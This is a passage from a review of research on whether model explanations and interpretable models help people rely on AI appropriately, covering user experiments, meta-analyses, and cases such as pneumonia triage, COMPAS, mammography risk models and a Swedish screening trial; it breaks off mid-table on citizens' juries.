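In an invented example, a lender can choose between an opaque model that is right 90% of the time and a clearer one that is right 87% of the time. Loan officers catch 10% of the opaque model's errors and 40% of the clearer model's, and they wrongly override 2% of either model's correct answers. The officers' final decisions are right 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 89.2% of the time with the opaque model and 0.87 × 0.98 + 0.13 × 0.40 = 90.5% of the time with the clearer one, even though the clearer model is less accurate on its own.

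This result holds only if the officers catch more than about 30% of the clearer model's errors and a clearer view of the model doesn't lead them to overrule it too often. If they overrode about 3.5% of its correct answers instead of 2%, its advantage would disappear.

These percentages depend on people's behaviour, so researchers have to measure them in experiments. They usually assign people at random to see a model's predictions with or without an explanation, and everyone judges the same cases. The model must be wrong in some of them, because otherwise accepting every answer would look like good judgement. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. Some researchers also vary whether the explanation is true. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers shuffled the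 reasons given for some insulin doses without telling the doctors. This can show whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

Machine-learning researchers rarely run experiments with people. Only 11% of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed included a user study of any kind.

Whether explanations seem to help also depends on the comparison. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight studies in which people made better decisions with a model and its explanations than on their own. In all eight, the model alone did better still. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. A lender that must keep a person in charge may be satisfied if that person decides better with help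 than without it. But if explanations are supposed to help people catch a model's errors, the person and model together should be able to do better than the model alone.

### A readable model and its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a readable model better than an opaque one. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

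People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature version. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment using prices typical of the whole United States had the same result.

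Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula made no significant difference to their corrections, but it again led to worse corrections among participants who saw no warning.

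These results fit Bell and colleagues' suggestion that the extra detail in readable models overwhelmed some of their participants. But the formula was useful to the researchers who ran the apartment experiment. They could see that it overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design apartments that it would misprice. Someone who examines a model before its release has time to look for such flaws, while someone pricing one apartment after another may not notice them, even with the formula on the screen.

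### Explanations that make people agree more

Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to help by choosing cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. If either is much better, the other can correct few of its errors. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the US law-school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants who got help saw the model's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as important. People who judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly earned a bonus, which they could not get by accepting all of the model's answers.

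On all three tasks, people who saw the model's answer and confidence did better than either people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with the model. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

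The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the model's preferred answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, because people became more likely to accept the answer in both cases. For a model that is right 84% of the time, reducing the share of correct answers that people override by one percentage point raises joint accuracy by 0.84 points. Reducing the share of errors they catch by five percentage points lowers it by 0.80 points, so the two changes would almost cancel.

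For the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could easily judge the reviews that the model got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from these obvious mistakes to rely on the model less.

### Doctors and a biased model

Medical training does not seem to prevent overreliance. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 clinicians in 13 states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations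 with the model's predictions.

Jabbour and colleagues found that the standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy 4.4 percentage points above baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop. By these figures, a hospital would lose more accuracy than it gained if the model were biased for more than about 28% of its patients.

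University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who had thought about the highlighted area could have seen that the model had no good reason for its diagnosis, so a more faithful explanation might not have helped.

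Two other medical studies found that a model's advice helped but its explanations added little. In one, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a benefit of one or two percentage points. The neurosurgeons also always saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the increase.

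The other study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured the balanced accuracy of 109 clinicians, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. A model's advice raised it from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but did increase the clinicians' trust and confidence.

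### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as

g = (average with person and model − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

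Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the model provided an explanation made no significant difference. They concluded that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and models divide the work.

The relative ability of the person and the model mattered far more. When people alone did better than the model alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the model was better, the combination did worse than the model (g = −0.54). For example, in two experiments with the same design, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the two together 90%, while for spotting fake hotel reviews the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%.

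Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, human review becomes less reliable the more the model outperforms its users. An organisation that chooses an opaque model because it far outperforms staff should not expect those staff to catch many of the model's errors, even with explanations.

The three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. The pattern is similar. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but where researchers had also tested the model alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the model (g = −0.35).

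This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, because they examined many characteristics separately and studies with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. The comparison with people alone also doesn't show whether people judged better or just agreed with the model more often. If a model is usually right and its users are not, an explanation that persuades them to accept every answer will improve their scores, even though they no longer catch any of the model's errors.

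### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, and users may not realise that these reasons can be unfaithful. In a preliminary study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), nine of the 16 participants thought that ChatGPT's responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers.

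In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw responses from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each response contained a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

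The first two columns of figures in the table show how often participants answered correctly. The last two show the joint accuracy calculated from these results using the formula, for a model that is right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Response contains | Model right | Model wrong | Joint accuracy, model 50% right | Joint accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
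| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation helped people in both cases. Providing sources alone is best if the model is right less than about 57% of the time. For a more accurate model, it is better to provide both sources and an explanation, because the extra agreement is usually with a correct answer.

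The last column assumes that people would treat a more accurate model in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test. If people did, their joint accuracy would be far below the model's own 90%, whatever the response contained. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so participants had little knowledge of their own to contribute.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions occurred naturally, and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have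 caused part of the difference.

The length of an explanation can also mislead people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On ROC-AUC, a measure of this ability on which guessing scores 0.5, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The evidence favoured no real difference between the two scores.

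The models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues therefore tested responses worded to match the model's internal confidence, so that they expressed uncertainty when it was low. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but did not know the right one. When participants changed a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

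### When checking is cheap

A person can use an explanation to catch an error by judging whether its reasoning sounds right, which the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study apparently failed to do. A person can also use it to check the answer against something else. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could do this with the sources provided, and some wrote that they had changed their answers when the sources contradicted Theta.

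Whether people check a model's answers depends partly on how much effort it takes. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of applicants and catching an error saves the lender $50. Checking one answer is worth $5 on average. If a loan officer who earns $30 an hour needs half an hour to review an applicant's file, the check costs $15 and isn't worth making. If the explanation points to two late payments on a bank statement, the check may take two minutes and cost $1. A SHAP value of 0.062 for "payment history" would not save the officer any time, because it doesn't identify which records to check.

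In the same example, a better model would make checking less worthwhile. If the model were wrong about only 1% of applicants, a check would be worth 50 cents, less than the $1 it costs. An officer could then reasonably accept every answer, although the remaining errors would still harm applicants.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not open any. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, while language models sometimes cite pages that do not exist or do not support the answer.

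Explanations seem to help most when people can check the answer with knowledge they already have or can get quickly, but the evidence for this is suggestive and limited. It fits the bird and book-review results, where people could see for themselves whether the model was right, and the benefit of pointing out an apartment's odd layout.

### Whether experiments understate the benefit

Most of these participants were new to the task, spent about 15 minutes on it and faced no consequences for mistakes. A loan officer who works with the same model for a year could learn where it fails and what its explanations mean. Some evidence suggests that the setting matters. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, where participants thought aloud in front of a researcher, they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found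 that paid online workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did.

The medical studies weaken this objection, since trained clinicians also gained little from explanations. But these clinicians, too, made their judgements outside ordinary practice, mostly from written cases or images. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested doctors in a more realistic setting. They examined mannequins in a simulated intensive-care unit, with a researcher playing the nurse, and received both safe and unsafe recommendations.

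Experiments may also overstate the benefit. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study learned after every review whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus for beating the model. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The experiments also measure only one use of explanations. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish people who make decisions with a model from developers, regulators and the people the model affects, who want explanations for other reasons. A rejected loan applicant may need an explanation to contest the decision, whether or not it helped the loan officer. A developer may use one to find and fix a fault before anyone relies on the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions almost identical across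 their groups, so their experiments could not measure how much accuracy improves when someone can read a model and repair it.

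## Cases from medicine and criminal justice

Some well-documented cases show what can happen when someone reads a model, finds a fault and repairs it. In this section, performance means ROC-AUC for models that rank patients by risk, the share of correct predictions for models that predict reoffending, and the share of cancers found in breast screening.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients, for reasons that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and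 colleagues, 2015) explains.

The project had also trained a less accurate system made of readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their death rate. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

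A hospital that used such a model for triage would have tended to send asthmatic patients home, denying them the care that had kept such patients alive. In an invented example, an average patient has log-odds of death of −2.2, or a 10% risk. Asthma subtracts 0.3, which lowers the predicted risk to 7.6%, so a hospital that admits only patients above 9% sends the asthmatic patient home. If that patient's true log-odds without intensive care are −1.7, the real risk is 15%.

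The researchers assumed that the neural networks, trained on the same patients, had learned the same link between asthma and low risk. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they were more worried about patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually aggressive care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them correct it by changing one weight.

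Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. Asthma therefore predicted survival for them too. Correcting the model would probably have made it safer for triage while slightly lowering its measured accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model, which had a curve for each of 46 features and terms for ten pairs of features, scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The project's neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, so the readable model roughly matched the neural network. The much larger gap between 0.86 and 0.77 came from a different data set.

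The additive model's lead over logistic regression is partly due to better inputs. Doctors had grouped ages and test results into ranges for the logistic regression, while the additive model used the exact values. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01, erasing most of its lead.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its graph made this easy to see. Other graphs showed the same suspicious pattern for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, both of which the original project had missed. The heart rate graph revealed a gap in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a recorded rate of zero, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered it normal.

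Finding such a fault is easier than repairing it. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the model adds no risk for asthma. If the doctor redraws the term to raise the risk, the records provide little basis for choosing how much, because most asthmatic patients received intensive care. Wheezing is also a feature and may carry part of the same pattern.

*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the original model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under normal care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a similar mismatch in a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a proxy for illness. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the program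 selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could have found this problem by asking what the program had learned to predict, without following its computation.

### COMPAS, a secret score

Judges in many countries use statistical risk scores when they decide on bail, sentences and probation. COMPAS, made by the US company Northpointe (now Equivant), rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and claimed the scores were biased against Black defendants. Later researchers disputed the claim. But according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), the scandal drew attention to other problems with secret scores, including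 possible violations of defendants' right to due process and the difficulty of checking that a score was based on correct facts.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether courts needed anything so complicated. Their program, CORELS, searches for the most accurate short list of rules and proves that no other list of the same kind does better on the training data, after a penalty for length. When they let it use only age and prior convictions, it produced this list:

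- If the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict a new offence within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three, predict a new offence.
- Otherwise, predict none.

Angelino and colleagues report that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A slightly longer list, which also used the defendant's sex, was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied by almost two percentage points between test samples, so the half-point difference means little.

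The comparison favoured the rule list in some ways. CORELS was trained on Broward County's own records, and COMPAS's ten-point score lost information when it was reduced to yes or no. But random forests and several other methods trained on the same records were not significantly more accurate than the rule list either. These methods received only yes-or-no facts, so a complex model with richer data might do better, although COMPAS, which uses 137 variables, did not. In independent work, Dressel and Farid also came close to COMPAS's accuracy with a logistic regression on age and prior convictions. Predicting reoffending seems to be one of the noisy problems on which simple models should do well, according to Semenova and colleagues' theory.

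*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) treats COMPAS's secrecy and its complexity as separate problems. According to Northpointe's documentation, COMPAS combines questionnaire answers into a few subscales, then takes a weighted sum of these and two measures of age. If so, the last step is simple, and outsiders cannot follow it mainly because Northpointe keeps the weights secret, which it could fix by publishing them.

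Even if COMPAS were published, its long questionnaire would still be prone to errors. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a score based on 137 answers has a 75% chance of containing at least one error. With nine answers, the chance is 9%. Some COMPAS answers are also hard to verify, such as how difficult a defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The remedy is a model with fewer inputs, ideally ones that a court can take from its records.

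The Public Safety Assessment has only nine factors, all published, but officials still miscalculated it in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. Anyone with the defendant's records can repeat the calculation. Nobody outside the company that owns COMPAS can do this for its score, and outsiders could not do it even for a three-line rule if the owner kept the rule secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard to explain how a model behaves overall. The documentation describes COMPAS as linear in age, so each extra year should lower the raw score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with almost no other risk factors. These lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50, so they did not form the straight line that the documentation implies.

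When ProPublica estimated the effect of race, it assumed that COMPAS scores varied linearly with age. After Rudin and colleagues allowed for a nonlinear relationship, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, except through race's links with age and criminal history. Their reconstruction relies on assumptions that only Northpointe can check. Both analyses are post-hoc explanations of a model that neither team could see.

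The readable rule list did not remove the racial disparity. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants, and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white defendants. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 versus 2.6 for white defendants). Angelino and colleagues do not claim that their list is fair, but a defence lawyer can see that it relies on past convictions and can argue that these convictions partly reflect how the police treated different groups.

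### Breast-cancer risk from mammograms

Each input to the pneumonia model and the rule list was meaningful by itself, unlike the pixels of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Mirai, a deep network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. One part extracts features from the four standard views, two of each breast, and another combines them.

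In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) altered images so that one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk from these images, even when they contained abnormalities that needed attention. This suggested that it relies heavily on differences between the left and right breast.

They therefore built AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's image network but replaces the later stages with a direct comparison of the left and right breasts. In each of the two pairs of views, it finds the area where the breasts differ most, then averages the two differences to get a risk score. It also draws a box around each area, so a radiologist can see which tissue determined the score. The radiologist still cannot see why that difference counted, because the features being compared come from the opaque image network.

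The table shows the ROC-AUC of both models on screening mammograms from Emory University's collection.

| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The difference in performance between the two models was statistically significant for every period when tested directly. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the models' confidence intervals overlap, but a direct test is more informative because both models scored the same women. Out of 100 pairs in which one woman develops cancer within a year, Mirai ranks about five more correctly than the more readable model does. Readability reduced accuracy here, but not in the other two cases.

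In the one-year results, AsymMirai scored 0.09 lower than Mirai among African American women and 0.05 lower among white women. These estimates are imprecise, so the drop in performance may not really differ between the groups. Both models did worse for African American women, who were badly underrepresented in Mirai's training data.

The boxes revealed errors. AsymMirai reacted to an implant that was missing from one of the images in a woman with breast implants, to poor positioning in a second woman, and to harmless calcium deposits in a third. Mirai correctly gave the first woman a low score but, like AsymMirai, overestimated the risk for the other two. Mirai gives only a number, whereas a radiologist could recognise AsymMirai's mistakes from the position of the box.

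Donnelly and colleagues also found that AsymMirai did much better when it highlighted the same tissue in successive examinations, with a three-year score of 0.92 for 183 such patients. Checking for this consistency might help doctors decide when to trust the model, but only five women in the wider group with consistent highlighting developed cancer.

AsymMirai is a separate model and cannot fully explain Mirai. The correlation between their scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for only about half of the variation in Mirai's scores. When the two models disagree, Donnelly and colleagues cannot say why Mirai reached a different result.

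### The Swedish screening trial

A hospital can also judge an opaque model by what happens to its patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial in Sweden's screening programme. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 105,915 women took part. For 53,043 of them, a model determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and helped the radiologists detect cancers. For the other 52,872, two radiologists read the images without AI.

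The trial measured sensitivity by comparing cancers found at screening with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

Sánchez reports that, per 1,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers at screening and 1.55 appeared later, a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without AI, they found 5.0 and 1.76 appeared later, a sensitivity of 73.8% (calculated before the rates were rounded). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI also had 44% fewer readings to do.

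This is strong evidence that radiologists working with the model found more cancers. It reflects the effects of any overreliance during the trial, which a test of the model alone would miss. Researchers could obtain this evidence without understanding how the model computed its outputs.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may otherwise have found some of the additional cancers later, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

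### Whether doctors need to know how a treatment works

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should value this kind of evidence more than explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) summarise his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. According to the argument, patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. London calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer a less accurate model without evidence of some other benefit if using it leads to missed diagnoses.

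On this view, a hospital should choose Mirai over AsymMirai unless it can show that the boxes help radiologists enough to offset the lost accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy does not by itself improve patients' health. Doctors may refuse to use a model they cannot understand, or misinterpret its output, so a less accurate but interpretable model could lead to better care. They think a preference for accurate black-box models could also be a lethal prejudice. This is a good objection to relying on a model's test score, but a trial like the Swedish one already measures some of these effects.

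A trial can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose the pneumonia researchers had tested their neural network on 5,000 patients and given another 5,000 normal care. If 5% of the patients had asthma, and sending them home raised their risk of death from 5% to 15%, the network would have caused 25 extra deaths. At an overall death rate of 11%, each group would have about 550 deaths, and chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 30. The researchers would probably detect the harm only if they looked at asthmatic patients separately, and a readable rule gave them a reason to do so.

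### When conditions change

The comparison with aspirin also leaves out how much a model's performance depends on the data it receives. Aspirin stays the same when a hospital buys a new scanner, but a model may perform differently on the new scanner's images. A trial measures a model's performance under the trial's conditions, so it cannot detect failures that begin after those conditions change.

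Mirai's results vary considerably between settings. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 for patients from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. The C-index is similar to ROC-AUC, with random guessing scoring 0.5, but it also accounts for when cancer develops. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, Mirai scored only 0.63. It scored 0.55 on images from one make of machine, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both useless and moderately good predictions.

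The proportion of patients who have cancer matters too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists found 307 of the 379 cancers without the AI and 284 with it, although they also raised fewer false alarms when they used it. No screening programme has such a high proportion of cancers, but a clinic for women with symptoms would have a higher proportion than the Swedish trial did.

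Doctors' own performance may change after a trial ends. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A later study of colonoscopies done without AI in four Polish centres found that this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between patients could explain part of the fall, but if doctors had come to depend on the AI's prompts, the original trial would not have shown it.

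Interpretability alone does not solve these problems. A radiologist might notice AsymMirai's box in an odd place after a change of scanner, but nobody could tell from a rule list that reoffending had become less common. Hospitals also need to keep checking predictions against outcomes.

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its ROC-AUC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had not recognised how poor it was. The researchers discovered this by comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes and did not need to know how the model worked, which supports London's emphasis on testing.

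### Language models in medical care

There is less evidence about large pre-trained models in medical care. Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from using the model.

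In another trial, researchers put serious errors into a language model's advice on three of six written cases. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, but those who received the faulty advice still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. Neither trial involved decisions about real patients.

AI failures in patient care may be starting to appear in legal records. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to harm. The General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, has also received complaints about doctors misusing AI. These are allegations, and they may not all involve language models.

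Even a proven claim would not show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many patients doctors treated with the same tool without harm, or how many errors went unnoticed. The pneumonia case has the same limitation. Researchers found the asthma pattern because one of their models happened to be readable, and nobody has counted the opaque models that contain something similar. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to check every case in a defined group, as they did for the sepsis model.

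## What the public, professionals and the law ask for

Many people say they want to understand the AI systems that affect them, but this is weak evidence of demand because saying so involves no trade-off. It is better to ask what they would give up for that understanding, or to look at what lawmakers and regulators require organisations to provide. In this section, performance means accuracy, except in a survey of bankers whose question also mentioned financial returns.

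### What the public would give up

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with a total of 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They told participants that an AI system is explainable if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. In the first study, 170 people considered 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for the system to be explainable, even if it was accurate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made the decision and systems that only advised a person. Representative samples in the two countries gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

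People also cared more about explanations when more was at stake. For five uses, including allocating vaccines and reviewing insurance claims, the researchers varied how serious the consequences were and how scarce the resource was. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49. In another study, average ratings stayed above 3.7 whether the system was right 60% or 90% of the time.

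The answers changed when more explainability meant less accuracy. Participants moved a slider between a "completely accurate" system that nobody could explain and a "completely explainable" one that was not at all accurate. On average, both a group of 112 people and a representative American sample of 1,344 preferred accuracy. The preference was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, so people were most willing to give up explanations when they had rated them most important.

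These preferences were mild. In the larger study, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, which means many people probably leaned towards explainability. Stakes and scarcity also had extremely small effects in that study, perhaps because each participant saw only one version of each use and had nothing to compare it with.

The slider also offered an unrealistic choice, because nobody would want a completely inaccurate system, however explainable. A hospital that chose AsymMirai over Mirai would lose only a little accuracy, and the slider does not show whether people would accept that loss. The slider also has no units, which was one of Rudin's objections to DARPA's curve. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy sound more attractive.

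### Two citizens' juries

People may answer differently after thinking for several days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose 18 members for each jury to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

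The jurors voted for one of three systems for each of four uses of AI. The first system was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as an expert, and people could know which facts mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
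|---|---|---|---|
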